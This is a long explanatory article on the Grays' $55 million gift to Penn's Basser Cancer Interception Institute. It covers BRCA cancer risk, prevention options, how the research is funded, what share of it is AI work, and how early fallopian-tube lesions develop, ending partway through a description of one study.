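# The Grays' $55 million gift and the Basser Cancer Interception Institute

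## The gift, its date, and the inherited risk it addresses

The Basser Cancer Interception Institute is a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) that tries to stop inherited cancers when the first abnormal cells appear, or before. Mindy and Jon Gray, who both graduated from Penn in 1992, founded it with a $55 million gift, which Penn announced on September 15, 2022. Jon Gray is president and chief operating officer of the investment firm Blackstone. The institute is part of Penn's Basser Center for BRCA, which the couple had founded ten years earlier for research and patient care. The center is named for two genes, BRCA1 and BRCA2. A person born with a harmful mutation in either gene, known as a carrier, has a much higher risk of breast cancer, ovarian cancer and several others.

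Penn Medicine's announcement, *$55 million gift creates new Cancer Interception Institute at Penn’s Basser Center* (2022), describes several uses for the money. Researchers will search the center's stored patient samples and a shared data resource, the Gray BRCA Pre-Cancer Atlas, for the earliest changes that lead to these cancers. They will also develop early detection methods that use AI and new kinds of imaging, and look for ways to block abnormal cell growth. The gift also pays for a clinical trials unit devoted to prevention. Some of its trials will follow a "window of opportunity" design, in which a woman who already plans to have her healthy breasts removed takes a candidate drug before the operation. Researchers can then check the drug's safety and look for its effects in the removed tissue. Penn did not give a separate dollar amount for any of these activities.

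### The 2026 article

On June 30, 2026, almost four years after the gift, the technology site The Next Web published *Jon and Mindy Gray bet $55M on AI to catch cancer*, which calls the institute new and gives no date for the gift. Readers who first learned of the gift there would reasonably assume it was made that summer.

The article describes the 2022 gift. The donors, sum and institute name match, and the article's account of the planned research follows Penn's 2022 release almost phrase for phrase. Records from the time confirm the year. The University of Pennsylvania's *Mindy and Jon Gray Gift Announcement* (2022) places the university's president at an event with the couple on September 14, the day before the public announcement. The Daily Pennsylvanian, the student newspaper, covered the gift in *Penn alumni donate $55 million to Basser Center for BRCA*. The Cancer Letter, a cancer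 research trade publication, followed on September 23 with *Mindy and Jon Gray gift $55M to Penn’s Basser Center for BRCA* (2022).

Penn Today's *New frontiers in cancer interception*, published on July 24, 2026, about three weeks after the Next Web article, still gives 2022 as the year the Grays' gift established the institute. No second gift of $55 million has come to light. The University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine's *Pitt Researchers Among Recipients of $35M for BRCA-Related Cancer Research* describes a separate $35 million round of research grants, which the couple's charity, the Gray Foundation, announced on June 30, 2026.

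### How the Basser Center began

Mindy Gray's sister, Faith Basser, died of BRCA-related ovarian cancer in 2002, at 44. In 2012 the Grays gave Penn $25 million to open a center in her name, with the oncologist Susan Domchek as its founding director. According to Penn Medicine, that first gift paid for a professorship, new faculty, an annual prize and better laboratory resources, including DNA vaccine production. Penn's leaders spoke even then of their hope of vaccinating carriers of BRCA mutations against cancer.

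After the 2022 gift, Penn put the couple's commitment to the university at more than $125 million, while Penn Today reports $115 million for the Basser Center alone. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported a 2019 gift of $10 million for student financial aid, which would account for the difference.

### What the two genes do

Everyone inherits one copy of BRCA1 and one of BRCA2 from each parent. Cells use these genes to make proteins that help repair broken DNA. The National Cancer Institute's *BRCA Gene Changes* explains that one working copy is enough to protect a cell. A carrier is born with one harmful copy in every cell and, nearly always, one working copy.

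Cancer can begin in a carrier when a single cell loses its good copy of the gene, which can happen at any age. That cell can no longer repair its DNA properly, so it picks up further damage and may eventually become cancerous. In people who aren't carriers, a cell would have to lose two good copies to reach the same state, which helps explain why carriers tend to develop cancer younger. Some carriers never develop it, because their cells may not lose the remaining good copy, or the loss may not lead to cancer. The Basser researchers see the cell that has just lost that copy as the natural target, since it is the first thing in a carrier's body that differs from healthy tissue.

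A carrier of either sex has a 50% chance of passing the mutation to each child, and a child who does not inherit it cannot pass it on. The National Cancer Institute estimates that 0.2–0.3% of people, or about 1 in 400, are carriers, as are about 2% of people of Ashkenazi Jewish descent. Many carriers do not know they have the mutation, though how many is less certain. The Gray Foundation's *BRCA Initiatives* estimates that there are 1 million unaware carriers in the United States. That looks high, because 0.3% of the country's roughly 340 million people is about 1 million carriers in total, including those who have been tested.

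The most recent risk figures, which cover a whole lifetime, come from the 2027 guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centers. FORCE, a charity for families with inherited cancer risk, reproduces them in its publications *BRCA1* and *BRCA2*.

| Cancer | BRCA1 carriers | BRCA2 carriers | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast (women) | 60–72% | 55–69% | 12.5% |
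| Ovarian, including fallopian tube | 39–58% | 13–29% | about 1% |
| Pancreatic | up to 5% | 3–10% | 1.7% |
| Prostate | up to 26% | 19–61% | 12–13% |
| Breast (men) | 0.2–1.2% | 2–7% | 0.1% |

The ranges are wide because risk varies between families and populations, and nobody can yet tell a carrier where in the range she falls. The figures also change as studies accumulate. For instance, the Basser Center for BRCA still lists a 5–10% risk of pancreatic cancer for BRCA2 carriers, while the range in the newer guidelines starts at 3%.

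Breast cancer is the most likely of these diseases in women, but the risk of ovarian cancer rises most steeply above the ordinary level, with a BRCA1 mutation multiplying it at least 35 times. Even at the top of the range, nine in ten BRCA2 carriers will never have pancreatic cancer, so any test for it will mostly examine healthy people. Breast cancers in BRCA1 carriers are more often "triple negative", which means they lack the three targets on which many breast cancer drugs depend, and they are harder to treat.

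### What carriers can do now

A carrier without cancer can have the organs at risk removed, be screened often, or take a drug that lowers the risk. Many women combine these. Surgery works best for preventing breast and ovarian cancer, according to the CDC guidance *Managing Risk for Hereditary Breast, Ovarian, and Related Cancers*.

The case for surgery is strongest for the ovaries. Guidelines recommend that women with a BRCA1 mutation have their ovaries and fallopian tubes removed between 35 and 40, and women with a BRCA2 mutation between 40 and 45, once they have had the children they want. The operation lowers the risk of ovarian cancer by as much as 90% and appears to save many lives. *Screening, Risk Reduction Strategies, and Clinical Management of Unaffected Carriers* (Abdel-Razeq and Mansour, 2025) describes a study that followed, for an average of nine years, 4,332 carriers who had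 never had cancer. Those who had the operation died from any cause at about a third of the rate of those who did not. The researchers estimated from these data that a woman with a BRCA1 mutation has a 25% chance of dying by 75 if she has the surgery at 35, and a 62% chance if she never has it. For BRCA2 the estimates were 14% and 28%. The women were not randomly assigned to surgery, and those who chose it may have been healthier or better cared for to begin with, so the true benefit could be smaller, though such differences would have to be very large to explain the whole gap.

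Removing the ovaries and tubes also ends a woman's fertility and, if she has not reached menopause, brings it on immediately. This can cause hot flashes, poor sleep and mood swings, and the early loss of estrogen weakens bones and raises the risk of heart disease. Hormone therapy is usually an option for younger women who have not had breast cancer. A small risk of cancer in the lining of the abdomen remains after the operation. Because most ovarian cancers in carriers seem to begin in the tubes, researchers are studying whether carriers can have only the tubes removed at first and keep their ovaries for longer, but nobody yet knows how well that protects them.

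Removing both breasts lowers the risk of breast cancer by about 90%. It is less clear whether the surgery helps healthy carriers live longer. In one comparison that Abdel-Razeq and Mansour report, researchers matched 827 carriers who had the operation with 827 who had not. Over about six years, the first group had 20 breast cancers, most of them hidden cancers, and the second had 100. Two women in the first group and seven in the second died of breast cancer, but with so few deaths the difference could easily be due to chance. The surgery is irreversible, it carries risks of bleeding and infection, and it can change how a woman feels about her body.

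Monitoring is the main alternative for the breasts. A female carrier starts yearly MRI scans at 25 and adds a yearly mammogram at 30. Screening finds tumors while they are small but doesn't prevent them, and a woman whose scan finds one may still need chemotherapy. MRI also produces more false alarms than mammography. There is fair evidence that MRI screening saves lives among women with BRCA1 mutations. In another study in the same review, of 2,488 carriers, women with BRCA1 mutations who had MRI screening died of breast cancer at a fifth of the rate of those who did not. The study included too few women with BRCA2 mutations, and too few deaths among them, to show whether screening saves lives in that group.

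Nothing comparable exists for the ovaries. Doctors once offered carriers ultrasound scans and a blood test for CA-125, a protein that ovarian cancers often release, but neither seems to find tumors early enough to improve long-term survival. A Polish study followed 1,814 women with BRCA1 mutations who had at least one screening ultrasound. Of the 659 who later had their ovaries removed, two died of ovarian or fallopian tube cancer, compared with 27 of the 1,155 who did not have the surgery.

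Guidelines suggest that some carriers discuss yearly pancreatic screening from age 50, using MRI or endoscopic ultrasound, in which a doctor passes a scope down the throat to view the pancreas from the stomach. NCCN gives this advice to all BRCA2 carriers, but to BRCA1 carriers only if a close relative has had pancreatic cancer. The Basser Center for BRCA offers this screening but acknowledges that there is little evidence it works. Men who carry a mutation can have yearly breast examinations from 35 and yearly blood tests for prostate cancer from 40.

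Drugs are the least disruptive choice and the least certain. Tamoxifen, which blocks the action of estrogen in the breast, cut breast cancer by up to half in a trial of more than 13,000 healthy women at raised risk. There are few data on carriers, and the drug may help BRCA1 carriers less because their tumors often do not respond to estrogen. One study compared 202 carriers who had taken tamoxifen or a similar drug with 496 who had not. Breast cancer developed in 10.9% of the users and 14.3% of the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Nearly a third of the users had stopped within two years, which may have weakened any effect. Tamoxifen slightly raises the risk of uterine cancer, blood clots and cataracts. Birth control pills are linked to about half the usual risk of ovarian cancer, in carriers as in other women, but may raise the risk of breast cancer.

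Many carriers decline the preventive options available to them. Abdel-Razeq and Mansour cite a study in which only about a third of the carriers whom guidelines advised to have their breasts removed did so during follow-up, as did about a quarter of those advised to have their ovaries removed. In a survey of 4,578 healthy carriers, fewer than one in twenty had ever taken tamoxifen. A gentler method that worked would therefore help women who decline the current options and spare others an operation.

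### Interception

Interception means finding and stopping abnormal cells before they become an established cancer. It differs from mammography and MRI, which look for existing tumors, and from preventive surgery, which removes a healthy organ because cancer might develop there.

Domchek draws a comparison with two routine tests. In a colonoscopy, a doctor checks the bowel for polyps, small growths of which a few would turn into cancer over the years, and can remove them on the spot. HPV testing detects the virus that causes nearly all cervical cancer. If a woman tests positive, a doctor can examine her cervix and treat any abnormal cells long before they become dangerous. Both tests help doctors find precursor lesions, small areas of abnormal cells that may or may not turn into cancer, and there are simple ways to treat them.

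The comparison describes the goal well but makes it sound closer than it is. Doctors can see the bowel and the cervix directly and take samples with little risk, but the fallopian tubes and the pancreas lie deep in the abdomen, and their earliest lesions are too small for ordinary scans to show. Researchers must first find a biomarker of those lesions, such as a protein or a DNA pattern in the blood. They then need a treatment mild enough to give to a person who might never have become ill.

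Penn's 2022 release outlines how care might look if all of this succeeded, using the example of a woman who learns at 25 that she carries a mutation. Doctors would first monitor her closely, for instance with "liquid biopsies", blood tests that detect tiny traces of precancerous cells. At 40, as her risk rises, she would receive a vaccine to make her immune system attack precancerous cells, which Penn describes as setting back the biological clock. At 55 she might take a PARP inhibitor, which blocks a DNA repair process that cells without working BRCA genes depend on. Doctors already use these drugs to treat BRCA-related cancers and to keep them from returning. At 70 she might have another treatment, such as preventive radiation or immunotherapy. Each step would aim to clear or hold back any abnormal cells that had formed since the last one.

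No carrier receives this plan today. Penn offered it as an example of what future care "could potentially include". None of its four steps appears in the guidelines for healthy BRCA1 carriers as FORCE described them in October 2026, and vaccines for carriers are still in trials.

The plan's timing also fits poorly with present care. A woman with a BRCA1 mutation who follows the guidelines will have had her ovaries removed by 40, when the plan reaches its vaccine. For interception to spare her that operation, the first-stage blood tests must work well enough for the ovaries to justify waiting, and every ovarian screening method so far has had disappointing results. Surgery at 35 is associated with an estimated fall in the chance of dying by 75 from 62% to 25%, and any replacement would have to come near that reduction before a doctor could responsibly recommend it. A new method for the breast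 could join existing care with much less risk, because MRI already offers a reasonable alternative to surgery.

### How to judge a test

Research on early detection often uses three measures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Many tests produce a score, and lowering the cutoff for a positive result raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. The AUC, which doesn't depend on the cutoff, is the chance that a test gives a random person with the disease a higher score than a random person without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

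These numbers can make the test look better than it is. In the British ALDO study, which Abdel-Razeq and Mansour also describe, 767 of 875 carriers who had put off having their ovaries removed took at least one surveillance test, with tests scheduled every four months. The reported sensitivity was 87.5% and the specificity 99.9%. But there were only eight ovarian cancers, so one more miss would have lowered the sensitivity to 75%. Screening detected six of the cancers, three of them at an early stage, but the researchers counted anything up to stage IIIa as early, and by that stage the disease has spread beyond the pelvis or into lymph nodes. A test for interception would have to detect a lesion before it becomes cancer. Other researchers warned that the ALDO results might falsely reassure women who were putting off surgery.

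## Who pays for the research, and how much of it is AI

By June 2026 Mindy and Jon Gray had given more than $235 million to BRCA causes, according to the University of Pittsburgh School of Medicine. The $55 million for the institute is less than a quarter of that. Most of the rest went to the Basser Center or, through the Gray Foundation, to researchers elsewhere. The center also has other donors and makes its own grants.

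Reports often run these streams together. When scientists at the Boston cancer center Dana-Farber won a Gray Foundation grant with colleagues in Texas and at Penn, Dana-Farber attributed it to the foundation's "Basser Initiative", which makes it sound like money from the Basser Center. In fact the Basser Center for BRCA and the foundation run separate competitions. Their most recent terms are:

| Grant | Who can receive it | Maximum size |
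|---|---|---|
| Basser Center, internal | Penn faculty | $200,000 a year for two years |
| Basser Center, internal early career | Penn fellows, postdoctoral researchers and instructors | $100,000 for one year |
| Basser Center, external | Faculty at other institutions | $150,000 a year for two years |
| Gray Foundation, Team Science | Teams from several disciplines, worldwide | $1 million a year for three years |
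| Gray Foundation, Atlas Discovery | Faculty worldwide who use data from the Gray BRCA Pre-Cancer Atlas | $250,000 a year for two years |

### The institute and the Basser Center

Because Penn has not broken down the $55 million, outsiders cannot tell how much of it goes to AI. The institute's web page, the Basser Center for BRCA's *Halting Cancer in Its Tracks*, lists three projects that the institute funds, one led by Lewis Chodosh, one by Bryson Katona and Sydney Shaffer, and one by Gregory Bowman. The page gives no amounts. It still contains editors' requests for missing text, so the list may well be incomplete.

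The $55 million would pay for 137 of the center's largest internal grants, at $400,000 each, or 183 of its external ones, at $300,000. This comparison only illustrates scale, because the gift also has to support a trials unit, and a trial in people usually costs much more than a laboratory project.

The center was making grants long before the institute existed, so a Basser grant is weak evidence of how the institute spends its money. Penn's 2014 release, *Penn Medicine's Basser Research Center for BRCA announces $6.9 million*, introduced the first external awards eight years before the $55 million gift. The external grants have recently become larger and more closely tied to interception. In 2025 they were worth up to $100,000 for one year, and the center invited proposals in basic science, prevention and early detection. The current call, the Basser Center for BRCA's *External Research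 Grant Program*, covers subjects such as early lesions, individual risk, and why BRCA mutations cause cancer in some organs and not others. Projects that already have a national peer-reviewed grant are ineligible. The center has delayed the 2026 round until later in the year.

Other donors pay for some of the best-known work at the Basser Center for BRCA. By 2022 nearly 5,000 people besides the Grays had given money. *The Basser Brief*, the center's report to donors, lists the Grays and five other individuals or couples who each gave at least $500,000 between January 2024 and June 2025. Julie and Martin Franklin founded the center's program for men with BRCA mutations. The Becker family supports research on intercepting pancreatic cancer. A fundraising drive in December 2024, with matching money from the Grays, raised $2.2 million that the center can spend as it likes.

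Several donors also fund a fellowship for young researchers. Penn Medicine's *Support for trainees ensures a bright future for BRCA science* (2026) describes how one fellow, Minh Than, was the lead author of a laboratory study of pancreatic cancer interception in *Science*. The $55 million therefore did not necessarily fund every advance in interception that Penn reports.

### The Gray Foundation's grants

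The Grays set up their foundation in 2014, and it has held three large rounds of BRCA research grants. In 2019 it gave $25 million to seven teams, which it chose from over 50 applications after a symposium on where money would help most. Each team could receive up to $5 million. In 2023 it gave another $25 million to seven teams, from more than 55 applications. In the round of June 30, 2026, it gave $35 million to 16 teams, from more than 85 applications. These rounds total $85 million, so the foundation's own figure of more than $100 million for team science must include other grants.

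The foundation's aims have narrowed since its 2019 round, which covered treatment as well as detection. The Gray Foundation's 2025 guidelines for Team Science exclude any proposal that deals only with treatment or with late-stage cancer. Companies cannot apply, and universities can use no more than 10% of a grant for overhead. The foundation asks researchers to add relevant data to the Gray BRCA Pre-Cancer Atlas, and it favors projects that involve Tel Aviv University, whose medical faculty received a separate $125 million gift in 2025. That gift helps explain the rapid growth in the couple's giving to all causes, which Penn put at over $250 million in 2022 and the Gray Foundation's *Advancing BRCA Science* now puts at $600 million. The Next Web's 2026 article still gave the figure as "well past $250 million".

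At least one of the 16 awards for 2026 seems to belong to the smaller Atlas program, although Pittsburgh and Harvard Medical School both describe all 16 as three-year Team Science grants. *Azizi and McFaline-Figueroa Labs Earn Prestigious Gray Foundation Award* (Hadley, 2026) reports that Elham Azizi of Columbia University, one of the 16 recipients, will receive up to $500,000 over two years. Those are the terms of the Gray Foundation's *Gray BRCA Pre-Cancer Atlas Discovery Program* (2025), which took applications on the same timetable as Team Science.

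The announcements do not say how the 16 awards are split between Team Science and Atlas grants, but the limits on award size narrow the possibilities. A Team Science grant can reach $3 million and an Atlas grant $500,000, so ten Team Science grants and six Atlas grants would total at most $33 million, which is less than the $35 million announced. If the foundation kept to its limits and the $35 million covers only these awards, between 11 and 15 are Team Science grants and the other one to five are Atlas grants.

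UCSF's *Two BRCA-related opportunities from Gray Foundation*, a notice to researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, lists AI, machine learning and deep learning among the topics of the Atlas program. Its list of Team Science topics includes "new technologies" but doesn't mention AI. Five Atlas grants would cost at most $2.5 million, or about 7% of the round. Spending on AI could be considerably higher than that, because some Team Science projects use it too. One of them, led by the Technion in Israel, is developing AI to read MRI scans for ovarian cancer, according to Ynetnews' *A Smarter Scan for Ovarian Cancer* (2026).

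### How much of the work is AI

The Next Web reported of the institute that AI "sits close to the centre of how it intends to work". AI has a smaller part in Penn's announcement of the gift. The version in Penn Today mentions it twice, once alongside biomarkers and once alongside new kinds of imaging, both times as a way to detect cancer early, which is only one part of the plan. The institute's page does not mention AI and is mostly about a vaccine trial. One of the five highlights of interception research in *The Basser Brief* involves AI.

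The center's grants suggest much the same. Its grants page has 45 entries, 9 current and 36 past, and two mention AI or deep learning, a form of AI that learns patterns from large numbers of examples. The current grant went to Yoseph Barash, a computational biologist at Penn. The past one went to Michiel Simons of Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, to add a deep learning model to pathologists' assessment of STIC (serous tubal intraepithelial carcinoma), a fallopian tube lesion that can develop into ovarian cancer. The Basser Center for BRCA's longer list, *Past Internal Grants Awardees*, covers 98 past internal and external grants and adds no others that mention either.

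Counting titles misses some AI work. An earlier version of the grants page, from July 2025, lists a project by Barash and the geneticist Katherine Nathanson on variants in breast cancer genes. Its title does not mention AI, although Barash's laboratory specializes in machine learning. That grant is also missing from the longer list, which is evidently incomplete. The lists also omit the AI blood test that Ronny Drapkin of Penn is developing with a colleague at Johns Hopkins. However, the Basser Center for BRCA's *Past Grant Awardees* has fuller descriptions of 16 internal grants from 2014 to 2023, and none mentions AI, so counting titles probably misses little AI work from those years.

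Even if the true number were several times higher, AI projects would be a small minority of the center's grants. AI's share of the institute's research is harder to judge, because these grants may not come from the $55 million and Penn has not published a full list of what the gift funds. But the headline claim that the Grays "bet $55M on AI" goes well beyond the public evidence, which describes a broad program of prevention research with AI as one of its tools for early detection.

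### Barash's project on non-coding variants

Barash's current grant funds an AI-based analysis of "non-coding variants" in BRCA1 and BRCA2, with experiments to check the results. A variant is a place where a person's DNA differs from the usual sequence. Only part of a gene codes for a protein. The non-coding parts include stretches that the cell cuts out before making the protein, and others that help control how much protein it makes. Geneticists can often tell that a variant in the coding part is harmful, for instance because it cuts the protein short. Non-coding variants are harder to interpret, so a person who has one may not know whether she is a carrier.

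Some of these variants cause harm by disrupting splicing. To use a gene, a cell first copies it into RNA, then cuts out the non-coding stretches, called introns, and joins the remaining pieces, called exons. Short signals in the sequence mark where to cut. A variant can destroy one of these signals or create a false one, so that the cell leaves out an exon or keeps part of an intron. The resulting protein often doesn't work.

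A splicing model learns from known genes what the signals look like, then estimates how likely the cell is to cut at each point in a stretch of DNA. Researchers run it on the usual sequence and on the sequence with the variant, and compare the results. In an invented example, if the chance of a cut at the end of an exon fell from 95% to 10%, the variant would score 0.85. *SpliceSelectNet*, a paper on one such model, uses the largest difference anywhere in the sequence and classes the variant as harmful if that difference exceeds a set threshold. The paper's tests included BRCA1 and BRCA2 variants.

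The score is only a prediction, so researchers need to test the variant in cells. They can insert a piece of the gene, with and without the variant, and examine the RNA that the cells produce. They can also check whether cells with the variant survive. In *Application of the ACMG/AMP Framework to Capture Evidence*, a group that develops standards for interpreting variants compared SpliceAI, a widely used model, and ten other tools with the results of a survival experiment on 414 BRCA1 variants. The cells need a working BRCA1 gene to live, so researchers could tell from cell deaths that 102 variants disabled the gene and 312 left it working.

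That comparison was easier for the tools than real cases would be, because the group left out variants with intermediate effects. All the variants were also in or near exons, so the comparison shows little about how well the tools handle changes deep inside introns or in the regions that control a gene's output.

The center lists only the title of Barash's BRCA project, but his other work shows how he is likely to approach it. According to Penn Medicine, his laboratory trains machine learning models on large sets of RNA measurements and then tests their predictions by experiment. In a related NIH project, *Identifying regulatory uORFs as a targetable axis for hereditary disease*, Barash's team predicts which short sequences near the start of a gene's RNA affect how much protein the cell makes. To test a prediction, the team joins the candidate sequence to the gene for luciferase, the enzyme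 that makes fireflies glow. The brightness of the cells shows how much luciferase they make. The team uses the results to improve its next predictions.

If the BRCA project succeeds, more people could learn whether they are carriers. The Next Web described a quite different use of AI, in which a model detects the first signs of cancer in blood or tissue. Even if the BRCA project succeeds, some carriers would still not know how much their variant raises their risk of cancer. An experiment can show that a variant weakens the gene, but measuring the added risk takes data from families or large groups of patients.

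## How the first abnormal cells are mapped

A genetic test can show that a person is a carrier, but not where or when a cancer will begin. To learn how these cancers start, researchers examine surgically removed tissue for the earliest differences from healthy tissue. The clearest example so far comes from the fallopian tube.

### From one faulty copy to a precursor lesion

In 1971 the geneticist Alfred Knudson proposed that some cancers need two "hits" to the same protective gene. A BRCA carrier inherits the first hit, and the second occurs when a cell loses its working copy of the gene. That cell can no longer accurately repair breaks through both strands of its DNA. A healthy cell that has duplicated its DNA before dividing can mend such a break by copying the missing stretch from the duplicate. Without the BRCA proteins, a cell relies on cruder repairs that can delete DNA or join the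 wrong ends. Its descendants therefore build up mutations and gain, lose or rearrange pieces of chromosome. Only a few of these changes help a cell grow, but a patch of cells that have them can become a precursor lesion.

The order of events is probably less simple, because a normal cell that loses both copies of BRCA1 usually stops dividing or dies. *Haploinsufficiency for BRCA1 leads to cell-type-specific genomic instability and premature senescence*, a study of human breast cells, cites an experiment in which cells with one faulty copy could not survive losing the other while their safety checks still worked. It also cites breast tumors in which mutations in two other protective genes, TP53 and PTEN, came before the loss of the second BRCA1 copy. TP53 makes p53, a protein that halts or kills cells with damaged DNA, so a cell may need to disable p53 before it can survive without BRCA1.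 Some support for this order comes from the fallopian tube, where cells with mutated TP53 appear well before anything that looks like cancer.

### Whether one faulty copy already does harm

In the two-hit account, a carrier's cells are normal until they lose the second, working copy of the gene. Some researchers think one faulty copy changes cells from the start, an effect called haploinsufficiency. The best-known evidence comes from Carman Li, who did the work at Harvard Medical School and is now an investigator at the Basser Center for BRCA.

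In *How Even One Faulty Copy of the BRCA1 Gene Can Fuel Breast Cancer*, Gaige describes the experiment, which the Gray Foundation helped fund. Li's team compared mice born with one faulty copy of the gene to mice born with two good ones. The researchers switched off every good copy in both groups at the same time. The mice born with a faulty copy developed breast tumors about 20 weeks earlier than the others. If only the complete loss of the gene mattered, both groups should have developed tumors at about the same age.

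The team found that the way cells package their DNA may help explain the early tumors. In mice with one faulty copy of Brca1, the packaging was looser around some genes that promote cancer, including WNT10A, which helps control cell growth. This made those genes easier to switch on. Li (2024) concluded in *Brca1 haploinsufficiency promotes early tumor onset and epigenetic alterations in a mouse model* that the two-hit account cannot fully explain the early tumors.

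The experiment shows that a faulty copy gives cancer a head start, but not that one faulty copy can cause cancer on its own, because every mouse in the comparison ended up with no working copy. Gaige's article overstates this by calling a single faulty copy "sufficient to ignite tumor growth". The Basser Center for BRCA calls Li's mice the first engineered with a single mutated copy, but *Reviewing the characteristics of BRCA and PALB2-related cancers in the precision medicine era* describes earlier ones, which researchers could not tell apart from ordinary mice. Li's team probably saw a difference because it controlled when the cells lost their remaining copies.

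Human cells also show effects of a single faulty copy. Pathania, Bade and colleagues (2014) grew breast and skin-type cells from carriers in *BRCA1 haploinsufficiency for replication stress suppression in primary cells*. The cells still repaired double-strand breaks but were poor at rescuing stalled DNA copying, which is another source of damage. *BRCA1 mutations attenuate super-enhancer function and chromatin looping in haploinsufficient human breast epithelial cells* reports that carriers' breast cells had lost many of the DNA regions that strongly boost nearby genes' activity. The surrounding tissue may matter too. In *Preneoplastic stromal cells promote BRCA1-mediated breast tumorigenesis*, supporting cells from carriers' cancer-free breasts released more signals that encourage neighboring cells to divide.

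*Mutational profiles of spontaneous and radiation-related mammary carcinomas in a rat model* compared rats that had one faulty copy with normal rats and found that breast tumors in both groups contained similar numbers of small mutations and appeared at similar ages. This counts against the idea that one faulty copy speeds up cancer by letting mutations accumulate, but it doesn't rule out Li's explanation that the packaging of DNA changes instead.

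Researchers would need to compare carriers' cells that still have their good copy with cells from other women of the same age and childbearing history. Joan Brugge, who led the Harvard study, told Drug Discovery News in *A new twist on the BRCA1 cancer gene* that this would take many more samples, perhaps from a consortium of women. If the changes seen in mice were common in carriers and rare in other women, the case for early harm would be much stronger, though the changes might still be harmless. A more decisive test would be to reverse the changes in animals and see whether tumors came later or not at all.

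The answer affects what interception should target. If carriers' cells are normal until they lose the second copy of the gene, a treatment has to find and remove rare abnormal cells. If all of a carrier's breast cells are already slightly altered, a drug might correct the whole organ before any lesion forms.

### How ovarian cancer begins in the fallopian tube

About 90% of ovarian cancers in carriers are high-grade serous carcinoma, an aggressive type, according to Bouwmeester, Gootzen and colleagues (2026), in *Additional sectioning and AI‐assisted diagnosis reveal underdiagnosis of serous (pre)malignancies*. Doctors long assumed it began in the ovary, but around 2001, European researchers who closely examined tissue from BRCA1 carriers found abnormal cells in the fallopian tubes instead. *Serous tubal intraepithelial carcinoma*, a 2025 review, summarizes the evidence since then. Tubal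 lesions share mutations with the cancers, and at least three population studies found less ovarian cancer among women whose tubes had been removed.

The lining of a healthy fallopian tube consists mainly of ciliated cells, which have tiny moving hairs, and secretory cells, which release fluid. The cancer starts in secretory cells, usually in the fimbriae, the fringe at the end of the tube nearest the ovary. *The Many Faces of Serous Neoplasms and Related Lesions of the Female Pelvis* describes how the lining first develops patches made up mostly of secretory cells. Repeated inflammation may then damage their DNA, and some cells acquire a TP53 mutation. A row of 12 or more such cells is called a "p53 signature". The cells look normal under a microscope and rarely divide, but they stain strongly for p53.

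p53 signatures are too common for most of them to become cancer. *BRCA and Early Events in the Development of Serous Ovarian Cancer* cites one study that found them in 11% of BRCA mutation carriers and 19% of other women, and another that found them in 24% and 33%. Only about 1% of women in the general population ever develop ovarian cancer. According to the same review, women born with a TP53 mutation in every cell do not have an increased rate of this cancer. The BRCA mutation therefore seems to matter at a later step, when a few of these patches progress and most do not. A blood test that detected p53 signatures would flag many women who were in no danger.

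The next stage is STIC. Its cells are dividing, crowded and disordered, with large, dark nuclei. Pathologists usually confirm it by staining for p53 and for Ki-67, a protein found in dividing cells. Under the usual criteria, more than 10% of the cells must contain Ki-67. A lesion that falls short is called a serous tubal intraepithelial lesion, or STIL. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since Bouwmeester and colleagues found that in 5 of 20 STICs, one edge met the criteria and the opposite edge did not.

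STIC is much rarer than a p53 signature. *Assessing the impact of deep-learning assistance on the histopathological diagnosis* (Bogaerts, Steenbeek and colleagues, 2024) reports that it occurs in about 0.1% of women at ordinary risk and is found in up to 3% of preventive operations on women at high risk. Estimates for carriers vary widely, and *Cell Origins of High-Grade Serous Ovarian Cancer* gives a range of 0–11.5%.

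The most widely cited estimate of timing comes from *High grade serous ovarian carcinomas originate in the fallopian tube*, which compared the DNA of tubal lesions, ovarian cancers and metastases from nine patients. Most of the mutations in the cancers were already present in the STICs. Because mutations accumulate over time, researchers can use the extra ones in a cancer to estimate roughly how long it took to develop. The study estimated that about seven years passed between the formation of a STIC and the start of an ovarian cancer, which then spread quickly. *Fallopian tube mutation could lead to early diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, in Pharmacy Times, reports an average of 6.5 years, based on only five patients. Later reviews repeat that figure as though it were well established.

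Seven years would give a test repeated every year or two ample time to find a lesion. But an average from five people is little guide to how fast the quickest lesions progress, and screening would be most likely to miss those. Cells from a STIC can also apparently break off and settle elsewhere in the abdomen before the lesion invades the tissue beneath it. Bouwmeester and colleagues studied five carriers whose preventive surgery had revealed a STIC and who later developed cancer in the lining of the abdomen. They cut through all the stored tubal tissue and found no invasive cancer in the samples from any of the five.

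### The Gray BRCA Pre-Cancer Atlas

The Gray BRCA Pre-Cancer Atlas is an online collection of measurements and images of these early stages from many laboratories. It covers the breast, ovary, pancreas and prostate, according to the Gray Foundation's *Gray BRCA Pre-Cancer Atlas* web page. Researchers anywhere can use the parts that are already public. In late 2025, the foundation still described the atlas as a developing resource.

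Preventive operations are a major source of tissue for this research because they can provide breasts and fallopian tubes from carriers with no known cancer. Cancer operations supply tissue from later stages, sometimes with precursor lesions beside the tumor. Early lesions of the pancreas and prostate are harder to collect because carriers do not normally have a healthy pancreas or prostate removed.

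One of the breast datasets comes from *A human breast atlas integrating single-cell proteomics and transcriptomics* (Gray, Li and colleagues, 2022), which combined three methods. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA in each cell to show which genes the cell is using. Mass cytometry measures proteins in each cell with metal-tagged antibodies. Both methods require breaking up the tissue, so researchers lose track of where each cell was. The third method, cyclic imaging, keeps the tissue intact and shows which cells are neighbors.

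The study linked particular types of breast cell to a woman's age, whether she had had children, and whether she had a BRCA2 mutation. It also identified cells that had features of two normally separate types and gene activity resembling that of aggressive breast cancers. Because of the links to age and childbearing, researchers could mistake an effect of age or pregnancy for an effect of the mutation if the carriers in a study were younger than the other women or had fewer children.

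### A study of 43 people

Kader, Lin and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to study the fallopian tube. In *Multimodal Spatial Profiling Reveals Immune Suppression and Microenvironment Remodeling in Fallopian Tube Precursors*, they examined 44 tissue specimens from 43 people treated at Penn or the Swedish Cancer Institute in Seattle. Ronny Drapkin of Penn co-led the study. Nineteen of the patients had no cancer, but pathologists had found a p53 signature or a STIC by chance after their tubes were removed. The other 24 had both a STIC and an invasive cancer.

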